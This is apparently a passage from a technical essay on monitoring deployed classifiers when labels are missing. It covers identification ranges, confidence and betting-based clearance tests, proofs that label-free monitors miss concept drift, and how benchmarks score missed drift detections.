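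The condition missing here is overlap, which means that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. Rambachan and colleagues require that chance to stay above a fixed minimum. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) allows the missing labels to take any values, but it still excludes groups in which no case has a label. A bank that approves a few applicants of every kind satisfies the condition. Alarm-triggered labelling violates it because no case gets a label while the monitor is silent.

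Labelling a random 1% of unflagged items would restore overlap. Liu and colleagues show that if labels are also missing at random, the range narrows to a single value, apart from sampling error. The operator would then be following the second view and estimating the harm rate from a sample.

### The range for the 17 chained campaigns

Sandoval and Topcu's five chains contained 17 attack campaigns. Twelve ended in an accepted repair, three in escalation to fine-tuning and two without an alarm. Their paper doesn't report an overall success rate, but readers can calculate one from its counts in several ways.

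| How to treat the uncertain campaigns | Share that ended at the required standard |
|---|---|
| Leave out the two that raised no alarm | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| Count those two as unknown | 12/17 to 14/17, or 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Count the three escalated campaigns as unknown too | 12/17 to 17/17, or 0.71 to 1 |

The first row shows only how often the system repaired itself after an alarm. Using it as an estimate for all 17 campaigns requires assuming that the two silent ones succeeded at the same rate as the rest. The second row gives a range without that assumption, and the range is fairly narrow because only two outcomes are unknown.

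The second row is still calculated as if every verdict of the acceptance check were correct. The re-examined disinformation episode showed that a probe can fail on 300 labels and pass on a larger set, so an escalation does not prove that the system was below the standard. The third row allows for such mistakes among the escalated campaigns. Some of the 12 accepted repairs may also have passed by luck, which would reduce the lower limit, but the counts don't show by how much.

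These ranges describe the 17 campaigns that took place. A forecast for the next campaign would need a wider range, to allow for chance and for the way each campaign depended on those before it.

### Alarm, clearance and undecided

Even where labels exist, failing to show harm is different from showing safety. Suppose an operator will tolerate an error rate of up to 15%, and labels a random sample of a month's traffic. A confidence interval for the error rate can fall in three places:

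- If its lower limit is above 15%, the operator has grounds for an alarm.
- If its upper limit is below 15%, the operator has a clearance.
- If it contains 15%, the result is undecided.

Suppose that 12% of the classifier's verdicts in the sample are wrong. With 300 labels, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 300), or 0.019, and the usual 95% interval runs from 8.3% to 15.7%, so the result is undecided. With 600 labels and the same observed rate, the interval runs from 9.4% to 14.6%, which is a clearance. Neither sample justifies an alarm, so an operator who recorded only alarms would have the same log in both cases.

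The number of labels required depends mainly on how close the observed rate is to the limit. Clearing a classifier takes about 140 labels at an observed rate of 10%, about 450 at 12%, and about 4,600 at 14%. If a classifier is only just good enough, any reasonable number of labels will therefore often be too few to settle whether it meets the limit.

Missing labels make clearance harder. Suppose reviewers draw 600 items, find 68 errors among 570 of them, and cannot agree on the other 30. The error rate in the sample would be 11.3% if the classifier were right on all 30 disputed items, and 16.3% if it were wrong on all of them. Missing labels for 5% of the items are therefore enough to undo the clearance, even before accounting for sampling error.

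Sandoval and Topcu report a real example, the episode that passed on the larger set. The standard required the system to catch at least 76.05% of unsafe items.

| System and test set | Unsafe items | Recall | 95% interval | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, 300 items | 47 | 0.723 | 0.582 to 0.831 | Fail |
| Classifier with probe, 300 items | 47 | 0.745 | 0.605 to 0.847 | Fail |
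| Classifier alone, 2,820 items | 573 | 0.764 | 0.728 to 0.797 | Pass |
| Classifier with probe, 2,820 items | 573 | 0.784 | 0.748 to 0.815 | Pass |

All four intervals contain the standard, so all four results are inconclusive. In the second row, the system caught 35 of the 47 unsafe items, and catching one more would have turned the failure into a pass. Even the larger set was too small. If recall stayed at 0.784, it would take about 1,200 unsafe items to raise the lower limit above the standard, which means labeling some 6,000 items at the same mix of traffic. A pass-or-fail check is a reasonable way to decide whether to install a repair, since the operator must either install it or not, but its results should not be recorded as clearances.

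A result can also be undecided because the old and new traffic are too different to compare. Oda (2026) built a monitor with a separate output for this situation, described in *What Changed?*. The monitor calculates two statistics from labeled cases in a reference window and a recent window. The first measures how easily a program can tell which window an input came from. It is 0 when the inputs are alike and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have nothing in common. The second measures how much the relation between input and label has changed. The two statistics can never add up to more than ln 2.

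The second statistic is therefore close to zero whenever the first is close to its maximum, whether or not the relation has changed. When the first exceeds 90% of its maximum, Oda's monitor reports the windows as "incomparable" and advises the operator to collect data or reset the reference window. The idea is sound, but the main benchmark barely tests it. Moving the cut-off to 80% or 95% changed none of the decisions because the simulated shifts were too mild to reach it.

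### Why repeated checks need wider limits

The intervals above are valid for only one check. An operator who keeps checking may stop when the estimated error rate happens to be low, and so clear a classifier that is above the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas dealt with the same problem of repeated checking for alarms. With a true error rate of 15%, one check has roughly a 2.5% chance of a false clearance, and twenty checks on separate samples would have a 40% chance of at least one. Checks on a single growing sample share most of their labels, so the risk keeps growing, but more slowly.

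Oda's simulations included borderline cases, in which the true change was about as large as the threshold. Repeated checks with ordinary intervals reached a firm decision in 63% of these runs, and those decisions split almost evenly between the two actions. A method designed for continuous checking left such cases undecided, but it took about 2 to 2.5 times as long to react to clear ones.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe such a method in terms of betting. To seek a clearance at 15%, the operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, label by label, that the error rate is below 15%. If *z* is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict, each label multiplies the money by

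1 + λ(0.15 − *z*)

where λ is the size of the bet. The best fixed bet against a true error rate of 12% is λ = 0.235, so each correct verdict multiplies the money by 1.035 and each error by 0.8. If the error rate is really 15%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and if the rate is higher, the operator loses on average. In a game with no advantage, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore look after every label, declare a clearance when the money reaches 20, and be wrong at most 5% of the time.

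| Labels, 12% of them errors | Ordinary 95% interval | Imaginary money |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8.3% to 15.7% | 3.1 |
| 600 | 9.4% to 14.6% | 9.5 |
| 800 | 9.7% to 14.3% | 20.0 |

At 600 labels, the ordinary interval gives a clearance but the betting test is still inconclusive. The betting test needs about 800 labels, or nearly 1,000 if the operator wants the same 2.5% risk of a false clearance that the ordinary interval has at a single check. In practice it would need even more, because the best bet depends on an error rate that the operator doesn't know.

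Timans and colleagues mainly use the opposite bet, which makes money when errors are frequent and so leads to an alarm. They tested it on image streams in which the proportion of unfamiliar pictures rose in steps. A plain running average of the errors closely tracked the true error rate but raised too many false alarms. The betting test kept false alarms within the permitted level but took longer to detect real failures.

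The protection against false alarms holds however the data change, but Timans and colleagues point out that a clearance from the reversed bet extends into the future only if the error rate is constant. An alarm is justified if the rate exceeds the limit at any point, whereas a clearance requires the rate to stay below the limit throughout. If the rate can change, winnings from a good month could outweigh the losses from a week when the rate was too high. When traffic drifts, a clearance therefore applies only to the average error rate over the period the operator sampled.

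### Whether a wide range can guide action

Operators may object that a sensitivity somewhere between 0.04 and 1 doesn't help them decide whether to keep a classifier running. They are right about that range, which supports only the decision to obtain some labels.

Narrower ranges can be enough, because a decision depends on whether the range crosses a threshold, not on its width. Suppose the operator in the 20,000-item example needs a sensitivity of at least 0.75. The classifier meets that target if it missed at most 266 harmful items, or 1.4% of the unflagged ones. The operator can then ask whether a harm rate above 1.4% among unflagged items is plausible, which is easier than estimating the rate. Rambachan and colleagues call such a figure a breakdown level, and calculate one for a credit score at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that left out unrecorded differences between funded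 and unfunded applicants, the score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. The breakdown level is the amount of unrecorded difference at which the gap in accuracy would disappear, and the bank can judge whether a difference that large is realistic.

The difference in errors between two classifiers can also be much more certain than the error rate of either one, because missing labels matter only where the classifiers disagree. Suppose a proposed replacement for the classifier in the example changes only 260 verdicts. It passes 160 items that the old classifier flagged, of which reviewers had found 150 harmless and 10 harmful, and it flags 100 unlabeled items that the old classifier passed. The first change removes 150 errors and adds 10. The second adds 100 errors if all the newly flagged items are harmless and removes 100 if all are harmful. The replacement therefore makes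 between 40 and 240 fewer errors, although the old classifier's total could be anything from 200 to 19,200 because 19,000 labels are missing.

Liu and colleagues prove a more general result. They fill in every missing label with the existing algorithm's decision, which makes that algorithm as hard as possible to beat. If an alternative still reduces the error rate for both of two groups, without widening the gap between their rates of positive decisions, it will do so whatever the true labels are. Their result, like the example, treats all errors alike. An operator who considers a missed harmful item much worse than a wrongly blocked one might reject the replacement, since in the worst case it lets through ten more harmful items and catches no new ones.

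Chen and colleagues found some experimental evidence that ranges can be more useful than single estimates. They took 10,459 approved home loans with known outcomes, simulated ten loan officers with different habits, and hid the outcomes of the loans those officers would have refused. They then trained one classifier to perform well in the worst case within the range, and another to rely on a single estimated value. The classifier trained on the range was more accurate, even on data designed to satisfy the assumption behind the single value. They suggest this is because the single value depends on a ratio that is hard to estimate. The refusals were simulated, so the result might be different with real loan officers.

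A more serious difficulty is that an operator can choose whichever cap gives the answer they want. Someone who wants to report a sensitivity of at least 0.8 need only assume that at most 1% of unflagged items are harmful. Stating the cap lets others challenge it, but the cap still needs support from outside the calculation, such as a recent audit.

The monitor itself could provide that support if tests show that it would almost certainly raise an alarm when the harm rate among unflagged items rose above 2%. A silent month is then a reason to adopt the 2% cap, and the lowest plausible sensitivity becomes 0.68. But the cap depends on the monitor being as sensitive in use as it was in the tests. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor detected fraud and material harm in every test, but it later missed a campaign of each.

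## Whether a monitor's tested sensitivity holds in deployment

A monitor has a different sensitivity for each kind of change, and a test measures only its response to the changes that the testers chose. Suppose that 60% of the harmful changes that could reach a content filter bring in new kinds of material, 25% make an existing kind slowly more common, and 15% alter only which items count as harmful. If the monitor detects these with probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, its overall sensitivity is

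0.60 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.70

A test that used only new material would have given a sensitivity of 0.95. The tested sensitivity holds in deployment only if the mix of changes resembles the mix in the test and the monitor still responds to each kind of change as it did in the test.

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal every change

Some changes are invisible to any monitor that works without labels. Let *X* stand for everything the monitor observes over a period, including the inputs and whatever it computes from them, such as the classifier's scores and internal states. The monitor calculates a statistic *g*(*X*) and raises an alarm if the result falls in some region *A*. The probability of an alarm is therefore

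P(alarm) = P(*g*(*X*) ∈ *A*)

The right-hand side depends only on the distribution of *X*, because the true labels don't appear in it. If the labels change while the distribution of *X* stays the same, the probability of an alarm doesn't change, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence about whether the labels changed. The proof holds however complicated *g* is, so it covers a neural network or a hundred monitors combined.

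Suppose fraudsters copy a courier's standard notice word for word. Genuine and fraudulent copies together make up 10% of all mail, and the filter passes every one. If the fraudulent share of these notices rises from 1% in June to 60% in December, missed fraud grows from 0.1% of all mail to 6%, while every word count, score and average stays the same.

An operator who labels messages only after alarms has only *X* until the first alarm. The June and December traffic would produce the same records with the same probability, so no analysis of those records could distinguish them. Labeling a small random sample could, because 300 messages would include about 18 missed frauds in December and probably none in June.

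Mougan Navarro (2025) makes the same distinction in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. A monitor can detect changes in the inputs without labels, but it can identify a change in the relation between inputs and labels only with some labels. Estimating how much performance has fallen is infeasible without further assumptions. One of the thesis's examples is a city-centre apartment whose price may have dropped sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic although the apartment was the same.

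The proof doesn't show how often such pure changes happen. Most real changes probably leave some trace in the inputs, and the monitor's sensitivity then depends on how strong that trace is.

### Two simulations of changed labels

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a simulation on 1.37 million loans. A simple model trained on loans from 2008 scored the loans of each later year up to 2018. Four monitors compared the model's scores, inputs, uncertainty and confidence in each year with those in 2008. Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcomes of 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013, without changing the inputs. None of the four measurements changed in any year.

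The readings could not have changed, because none of the monitors uses outcomes. This result therefore confirms that the software works as intended, but it is not independent evidence for the limit. Another comparison is more useful to operators. Solozobov added random noise to three of the inputs, then added the same noise while also flipping up to 20% of outcomes, and the monitors gave identical readings in both cases. So even when a reading rises, it may not reflect how much harm came with the change.

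In these simulations, ordinary changes in borrowers and lending had already triggered at least two of the four monitors in every year, and all four from 2012 onwards. With all four triggered, the combined alarm score was at its maximum, so extra noise could not raise it. An operator would learn no more from this constant alarm than from one that never sounds.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* examined a classifier that uses survey data about mental health in the technology industry to predict whether a person has sought treatment. The classifier relies heavily on whether the person's condition interferes with their work. The researchers weakened the relation between interference and treatment in a model of the data, simulating employees who still report interference but increasingly look after themselves instead of seeking treatment. Precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but a monitor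 based on reconstruction error never raised an alarm, and tests on the three most influential inputs found no significant change.

Another monitor, which measured the largest change in distribution across all 22 inputs, crossed its threshold at 14 of the 21 steps. The researchers attribute this to sampling noise, which must be right because the simulation did not change the distribution of inputs. These alarms show how a careless test can overstate sensitivity. The monitor raised an alarm at six of the last seven steps, after precision had fallen too far. A test of only those steps would give a sensitivity of 86%, although the monitor would have raised alarms just as often if nothing had changed.

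The detector that used labels did find the problem, and even if the labels had arrived a month late, it would have raised an alarm about a week after the simulated period ended. A monitor with no labels might never detect concept drift, while one with late labels would detect it later.

### Feedback on only one side of a decision

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a language model that releases an answer only if a confidence score is high enough. The operator learns whether an answer was right only if the model released it. The operator wants a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on released answers never exceeds a limit α. This guarantee must hold however the data change, even if an adversary controls them.

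Kotte's result is that an adversary can force any procedure that releases answers to break this guarantee. The proof takes two steps:

1. The procedure has to decide whether to release an answer before it learns whether the answer is right.
2. The adversary makes the first released answer wrong, so the average error is 1, which is above any useful limit.

The probability of breaking the limit is therefore equal to the probability that the procedure ever releases anything. If that probability is more than δ, the guarantee fails.

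The proof doesn't depend on which answers get feedback, although Kotte blames the one-sided feedback and recommends full feedback, in which the operator also learns whether the withheld answers were right. Even with full feedback, a procedure must release its first answer before the operator learns whether that answer is right, so the same adversary would defeat the procedure. Kotte's proven guarantee for full feedback covers a different quantity, the average expected error of all past answers above a confidence threshold, including those that the model withheld.

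Kotte tested the effect of one-sided feedback by calibrating models on one dataset and using them on another, in 16 combinations with an error limit of 10%. A monitor that learned only from released answers exceeded the limit in 14 of them. A monitor with full feedback never did, but only because it released nothing, since the models were too inaccurate on the new data to meet the limit without withholding many answers. It could detect this from the withheld answers, while the other monitor could detect it only by releasing wrong ones. On three easier streams, the monitor with full feedback released between 65% and 97% of answers and stayed within the limit.

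Kotte's operator sees the mistakes that reach users but not what the model withheld, while an operator who labels only after alarms doesn't see what got through while there was no alarm. In the second case, the comparison of June and December mail is a stronger argument than Kotte's proof, because it does depend on the missing feedback.

### What fewer false alarms cost

Changes that do alter the inputs can still escape a monitor that is set to avoid false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* ran five common detectors once a day for 30 days on census records in which nothing had changed. It then shifted one input, age, by 5 to 20 years, phasing the shift in over ten days. These are the averages over five runs with 200 records a day:

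| Detector | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 | Share of drift days with an alarm, 5-year shift | 10-year shift | 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (KS) | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Classifier trained to tell old records from new | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
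| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The detector in the bottom row had the lowest false-alarm rate but never detected the shift. An operator who chose a monitor by that rate would have chosen this one, and the absence of an alarm would not have been evidence that this kind of shift was absent. The study used the detector's default settings, so a better-tuned version might do well.

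Batch size mattered as much as the choice of detector. With 50 records a day, PSI, which compares histograms, raised a false alarm on all 30 days. It did so on 29 days with 100 records, 12 with 150 and none with 300 or more. Its usual threshold of 0.2 is not adjusted for how much histograms of small samples vary by chance. A hospital that adopted PSI after tests on 500 records a day, but had only 50 patients a day, would soon raise the threshold or switch the monitor off, and the tested sensitivity would no longer apply.

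The figures also depend on what counts as a detection. For the 5-year shift, KS raised an alarm on 30% of the drift days in each of the five runs, so its sensitivity was 0.30 counted by day and 1.00 counted by run. None of these figures measures sensitivity to harm, because the study didn't check whether a shift in age made any classifier less accurate.

Monitors that test many inputs every day often use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests. The study's detailed results don't support its conclusion that the correction greatly reduces false alarms with some loss of sensitivity. The false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction, and the study reports no detection rates for the corrected versions. With 14 independent inputs and no correction, KS should have raised a false alarm on about half of all days, but the reported figure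 is 0.2 days out of 30. The "uncorrected" version may therefore already have included a correction.

There is still a trade-off, and its size can be calculated. Suppose a monitor tests 14 independent inputs once a day, and a change shifts the average of one input by three standard errors.

| Correction | False alarm on a given day | At least one false alarm in 30 days | Chance per day of detecting the changed input |
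|---|---|---|---|
| None (5% for each test) | 51% | almost 100% | 85% |
| For 14 inputs | 5% | 78% | 53% |
| For 14 inputs and 30 days | 0.2% | 5% | 20% |

An operator who wants few false alarms in a month has to accept a monitor that detects this change on only one day in five. If the change lasts ten days, and the days are independent, the monitor still has an 89% chance of raising an alarm. The strict threshold mostly delays detection of lasting changes, but the monitor would miss a two-day change about two times in three.

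### Ten harm families and a lower limit of 0.74

A perfect test record can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The lower limit of 0.97 on the sensitivity of Sandoval and Topcu's monitor assumed that its 100 test runs were independent, but they came from only ten families of harmful material. Ten runs on fraud show that the monitor reliably detects that dataset's fraud items, but they are little evidence that it would detect material from a family that nobody tested.

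To predict how the monitor will handle a new family, it is safer to count families than runs. If the monitor detects a share *s* of all families, the chance that it detects ten randomly chosen ones is *s*¹⁰. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the value at which this chance is 5%:

*s*¹⁰ = 0.05, so *s* = 0.05^(1/10) = 0.74

The test is therefore consistent with a monitor that misses one in four new families. If the monitor missed that many and its false-alarm rate were still 0.156, the absence of an alarm would reduce a 10% probability of harm to 3.3%, not to 0.4%.

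The correct limit could lie between the two calculated ones, because runs within a family may be only partly alike. The results can't show how alike they are, because the monitor never missed and every run had the same outcome. Adding more seeds wouldn't help much. Raising the limit to 0.90 would take 29 families without a miss, and 0.95 would take 59.

Even 0.74 may be too high. The calculation treats the ten families as a random sample of future attacks, but all ten are categories of one dataset, and attackers will prefer attacks that get through. It also assumes a fresh baseline, but the monitor later missed two families it had always detected before, probably because earlier attacks had entered its reference mixture.

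### Decisions that change the outcomes

Operators can try to check a monitor against later outcomes, but the classifier's decisions may have changed those outcomes, an effect researchers call performativity. In *Validation is not enough*, a study of four AI systems used at a large healthcare organisation, Kopanitsa (2026) notes that using a clinical system can influence the outcome labels. Doctors treat the patients the system flags, and some of those patients then never develop the predicted condition.

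Suppose a hospital's classifier flags 100 patients a month as likely to deteriorate, and that treatment prevents half the cases among those who receive it.

| Period | Flagged patients who would deteriorate untreated | Share of flagged patients treated | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 60 | 100% | 30 | 0.30 |
| Doctors respond to fewer alerts | 60 | 50% | 45 | 0.45 |
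| Doctors respond to fewer alerts and the classifier gets worse | 40 | 50% | 30 | 0.30 |

In the middle row, the classifier seems to improve, although only the doctors' behaviour has changed. In the last row, its true precision has fallen from 0.60 to 0.40, but its recorded precision is the same as at launch. A monitor that tracked precision would raise no alarm, even with complete and immediate labels.

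The classifier's decisions also affect the records of unflagged patients. If doctors order fewer tests for patients it considers safe, they will diagnose fewer of the illnesses it missed, so the classifier will appear to improve.

The hospital could measure precision using only the flagged patients who weren't treated. This works if they are similar to the treated patients, but doctors probably treat the sickest first. Choosing at random whom to treat would solve the statistical problem but usually be unethical. Precision is easier to measure for a content filter, because reviewers can judge a blocked message by reading it, and blocking it doesn't change what it contains.

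### Monitors that estimate performance

Developers of label-free monitors have several replies to these objections. One is to estimate performance directly, so that harmless changes don't raise an alarm. The simplest method averages the classifier's confidence. If 900 of 1,000 verdicts have a confidence of 0.95 and the other 100 have 0.6, the estimated accuracy is 91.5%. If the split becomes 700 and 300, the estimate falls to 84.5%, which warns the operator about accuracy rather than about change in general.

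The estimate is right only if verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 are still correct 95% of the time. Solozobov notes that this calibration fails under severe drift. More refined methods, such as Amoukou and colleagues' error estimator, avoid some of this weakness. Performance-aware monitors can therefore reduce false alarms and may be more sensitive to visible changes, but they still can't detect concept drift that doesn't change the inputs.

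### Several monitors with different blind spots

Operators can also combine monitors that fail in different ways. Three monitors that each detect 80% of harmful changes would together detect 99.2% if their misses were independent, but only 80% if they all missed the same changes, such as changes that affect only the labels.

Solozobov suggests that disagreement between several classifiers could reveal concept drift or an attack that leaves the inputs looking normal. This can't work for pure concept drift if the classifiers are fixed, because their disagreement then depends only on the inputs, and Solozobov's own argument shows that such signals can't detect pure concept drift. It could work if one of the classifiers learned from recent labels. Early card disputes, user complaints and appeals also help, since they depend at least partly on the true label.

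Kopanitsa offers evidence that real failures often produce detectable signs if operators monitor the right signals. In the four clinical systems, missing inputs and delayed data gave early warning of problems, while monitoring based on outcomes detected them later. Changes in the availability and timing of data were also more strongly associated with declining performance than changes in the patient population. A new hospital procedure can alter both what a record means and when it arrives, so a monitor that tracks arrival times could detect a change that the recorded values would not show.

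This means there are fewer undetectable changes than the proof alone might suggest, but they still exist, and four systems in one organisation are too few to show how common they are. To calculate a monitor's sensitivity from such warnings, an operator would also need to know how many declines occurred without a warning.

### Inserting known cases into live traffic

Operators can also keep measuring a monitor's sensitivity by adding known harmful cases to its traffic. Airport security uses a similar method, threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags to check whether screeners notice them.

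To test a classifier, the operator inserts individual items and prevents them from reaching users. If the classifier catches 170 of 200 inserted items, its sensitivity to items of that kind is 0.85, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.90. Testing the monitor takes more items, because it responds to sustained changes rather than single items. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor typically raised its first alarm when an attack made up about 11.5% of traffic, and few operators would want to add that much harmful material to a live service. They could instead copy the live traffic to a second instance of the monitor, add the harmful items there, and record how long the alarm takes.

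Inserting test items into live traffic tests the monitor with its current baseline and threshold, which a test before release can't do. If Sandoval and Topcu had inserted fraud items after the fourth repair in their longest chain, they would probably have discovered before the real campaign began that the monitor no longer responded to fraud.

Testing the monitor with inserted items has limits. The operator has to keep these items out of the reference mixture, or the tests will make the monitor less sensitive. The items also represent only known harms. Finally, supporting a sensitivity of 0.95 requires 59 independent tests without a miss. At one test a week, that would take more than a year, and the monitor and the traffic may both change in that time.

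### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence of a monitor's sensitivity in a particular deployment is a list of harmful changes that people discovered without its help, with a record of whether the monitor raised an alarm in time for each one. Random audits, complaints and delayed outcomes can reveal such changes. Changes found only because of an alarm don't belong on the list, because the monitor detected all of them by definition.

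An audit that finds no harm in a period without alarms may show that the classifier was safe then, but it doesn't test the monitor's sensitivity, because there was nothing to detect. Sensitivity can be tested only on harmful changes, which may be rare. If audits and complaints reveal eight in two years and the monitor caught six, the estimated sensitivity is 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.97. The interval is wide, but unlike a laboratory figure, the estimate comes from changes that really happened. It will still be too high if audits and complaints tend to find the same conspicuous changes as the monitor.

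Operators can supplement this short list with inserted cases for known harms and with simulations that show which changes would matter. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* weakened the relations behind the classifier's five most influential inputs, one at a time, by up to half. Precision fell below the limit only when the link between interference with work and treatment was weakened. The cut needed was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 21% to 44%, and the results depend on the simulated relations being realistic. But the simulation identifies the relation whose weakening label-free monitors would miss and could do the most damage, so the operator knows where to use a limited number of labels.

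## How leaving out silent cases distorts published results

A monitor's published sensitivity and speed also depend on how researchers score the runs without an alarm. Suppose a researcher injects one harmful change into each of ten runs, and the monitor raises an alarm in six. The researcher can drop the four silent runs, count them as misses, or treat them as censored, recording only that an alarm would have taken longer than the run lasted.

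The three views of silence lead to different ways of handling silent runs. Anyone who takes silence as evidence of safety has to count the misses, because the strength of the evidence depends on them. If silence is missing data, dropping the silent runs is the same kind of error as verification bias, since the remaining runs don't represent all ten. If silence supports only a range of values, censoring fits, because it records a lower limit instead of a number.

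### Delay averaged over detected changes

Detection delay is the time from a change to the first alarm after it. A silent run has no delay to measure, so researchers usually average the delays of the other runs. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) calculates delays only from simulations in which its method detected the change, and reports the share of missed changes separately. *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2026) also reports delays and missed changes separately, and counts an alarm as a detection only if it falls within a time window around the true change.

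Averaging the delay over only the changes a monitor detects can make the monitor look faster when it has become worse. Suppose that half of all changes are large and half are small. At a low threshold, a monitor raises an alarm 100 items after a large change and 900 items after a small one, so its average delay is 500 items. At a higher threshold, it raises an alarm 150 items after a large change and never detects a small one. Its average delay falls to 150 items, although it misses half of the changes and detects the rest more slowly.

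The average delay may also come from very few runs. In one setting of *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only one run in three produced an alarm, long after the change. Oda's benchmark reports a delay for D3, a detector that looks only at inputs, even though D3 missed every concept drift. That delay must come from the streams in which the inputs changed.

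Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues used a stricter rule in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022). They ran 21 detectors on artificial data with ten random seeds, and compared delays only among detectors that never missed an abrupt change. On one dataset, this excluded 16 of the 21. The remaining delays are comparable because they all cover the same ten runs. However, the rule excludes a detector that missed three changes out of ten as well as one that missed all ten, and readers have to look up the difference in a separate table of miss rates.

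### Why one benchmark excludes misses

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tried to standardize such comparisons. They took seven real datasets, shuffled each one to remove any existing drift, and injected a single change at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change, and tested 14 detectors. An alarm counted as correct if it came after the change began and within a set number of items after the change was complete. That limit ranged from 500 to 2,500 items, depending on the dataset.

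Their measure of speed, normalised detection time, is the delay divided by this maximum. If the maximum is 2,500 items, an alarm 500 items after an abrupt change scores 0.2. They leave out missed changes "to avoid arbitrarily large penalties". A miss has no delay, so any score given to it would be arbitrary, and a large one could dominate the average. Nine detections at 0.2 and one miss scored as 10 would average 1.18, which is not close to any of the ten scores.

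Cerqueira and colleagues say readers should always interpret detection time alongside episode recall, the share of changes that produced at least one correct alarm. They prefer episode recall to ordinary recall, which counts repeated alarms for the same change as separate successes. If a monitor misses five changes out of ten and raises three alarms for each of the other five, its ordinary recall is 15/20, or 0.75, while its episode recall is 0.5.

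Missed changes can be scored using the maximum delay, which avoids the reasonable objection that penalties are arbitrary. A monitor that missed an abrupt change had raised no alarm by the deadline, so its normalised delay was more than 1. Scoring the miss as 1 uses the smallest value consistent with the record, and the average in the example becomes 0.28. Gradual changes need a higher value because the delay runs from the start of the change but the deadline runs from its end. In these experiments the change lasted as long as the maximum delay, so a correct alarm could score up to 2, although the paper gives the range as 0 to 1.

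Reporting two figures side by side describes one detector well, but it doesn't show which of two detectors is better if one is faster and the other misses fewer changes. Many cases are also excluded. SEED, one of the most consistent detectors in the benchmark, had an average recall of 0.58 when the researchers abruptly changed the label of one class, and 0.29 when they removed all items with high values of one input. ABCD(X), which monitors only inputs, had a recall of 0.96 when they rearranged the inputs and 0 when they changed labels, so it had no delays to average for the label changes.

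### A faster detector that misses most changes

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) shows how much the excluded cases matter. It compares detectors that track a classifier's errors on an artificial stream with gradual drifts. In the rows below, the classifier was a Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, a decision tree that updates itself as data arrive. DDM checks for a rise in the error rate, while ADWIN compares older and newer errors in a window whose length it adjusts.

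| Detector | Mean delay when it detected a drift | Share of drifts missed | Mean time between false alarms | Mean time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 358 items | 0.8 | 23,130 items | 14.4 |
| ADWIN | 405 items | 0.3 | 4,365 items | 7.2 |

Judged by mean delay, DDM is slightly faster, but it missed 80% of the drifts. Let *W* be the length of the detection window, the number of items after a drift within which an alarm counts. If each miss counts as a delay of *W*, the averages are

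DDM: 0.2 × 358 + 0.8*W* = 72 + 0.8*W*

ADWIN: 0.7 × 405 + 0.3*W* = 284 + 0.3*W*

The two average delays are equal when *W* is about 425 items, and ADWIN is faster for any longer window. With a window of 1,000 items, the average delay is 872 items for DDM and 584 for ADWIN. The actual window was probably longer. With a different classifier on the same stream, another detector had a mean delay of 2,858 items, so the window was at least that long if the researchers used the same one throughout. With a window of 3,000 items, the average delay is 2,472 items for DDM and 1,184 for ADWIN.

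Counting a miss as *W* does not overstate the delay, since the alarm would have taken at least that long. Both averages are therefore lower limits on the true mean delay, and DDM's is less complete because more of its delays are unknown.

However, the evidence about these two detectors is thin. The published ratios agree with the other columns only if the stream contained nine drifts, of which DDM detected two and ADWIN six. DDM's mean delay is therefore an average of only two delays, so a difference of 47 items between the two detectors' averages means very little. Using the exact shares, 2/9 and 6/9, moves the break-even window from about 425 to 429.

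Most of ADWIN's detections were probably genuine, but some may also have been false alarms that happened to fall within the 3,000-item window. If its false alarms came at random, one every 4,365 items on average, about half of all such windows would contain one, compared with 12% for DDM. However, these accidental alarms would come about 1,300 items into the window on average, and ADWIN's mean delay was only 405.

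### Why the mean time ratio favours the quieter detector

The last column of the table is an older summary score:

mean time ratio = (mean time between false alarms / mean delay) × (1 − share missed)

A higher score is better, so DDM appears to be twice as good as ADWIN. The formula accounts for misses, which reduce DDM's score to a third of what it would be with ADWIN's detection rate. But DDM also went more than five times as long as ADWIN between false alarms, and this outweighs the misses in the score. An operator who finds false alarms very disruptive might agree with that ranking. However, a detector can go a long time between false alarms simply by raising few alarms of any kind.

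The ratio can fall when a detector catches one more drift. If DDM had also detected a third drift, 1,000 items after it began, its mean delay would have risen to 572 and its detected share to 3/9. Its ratio would have dropped from 14.4 to 13.5, a worse score than it got by missing that drift.

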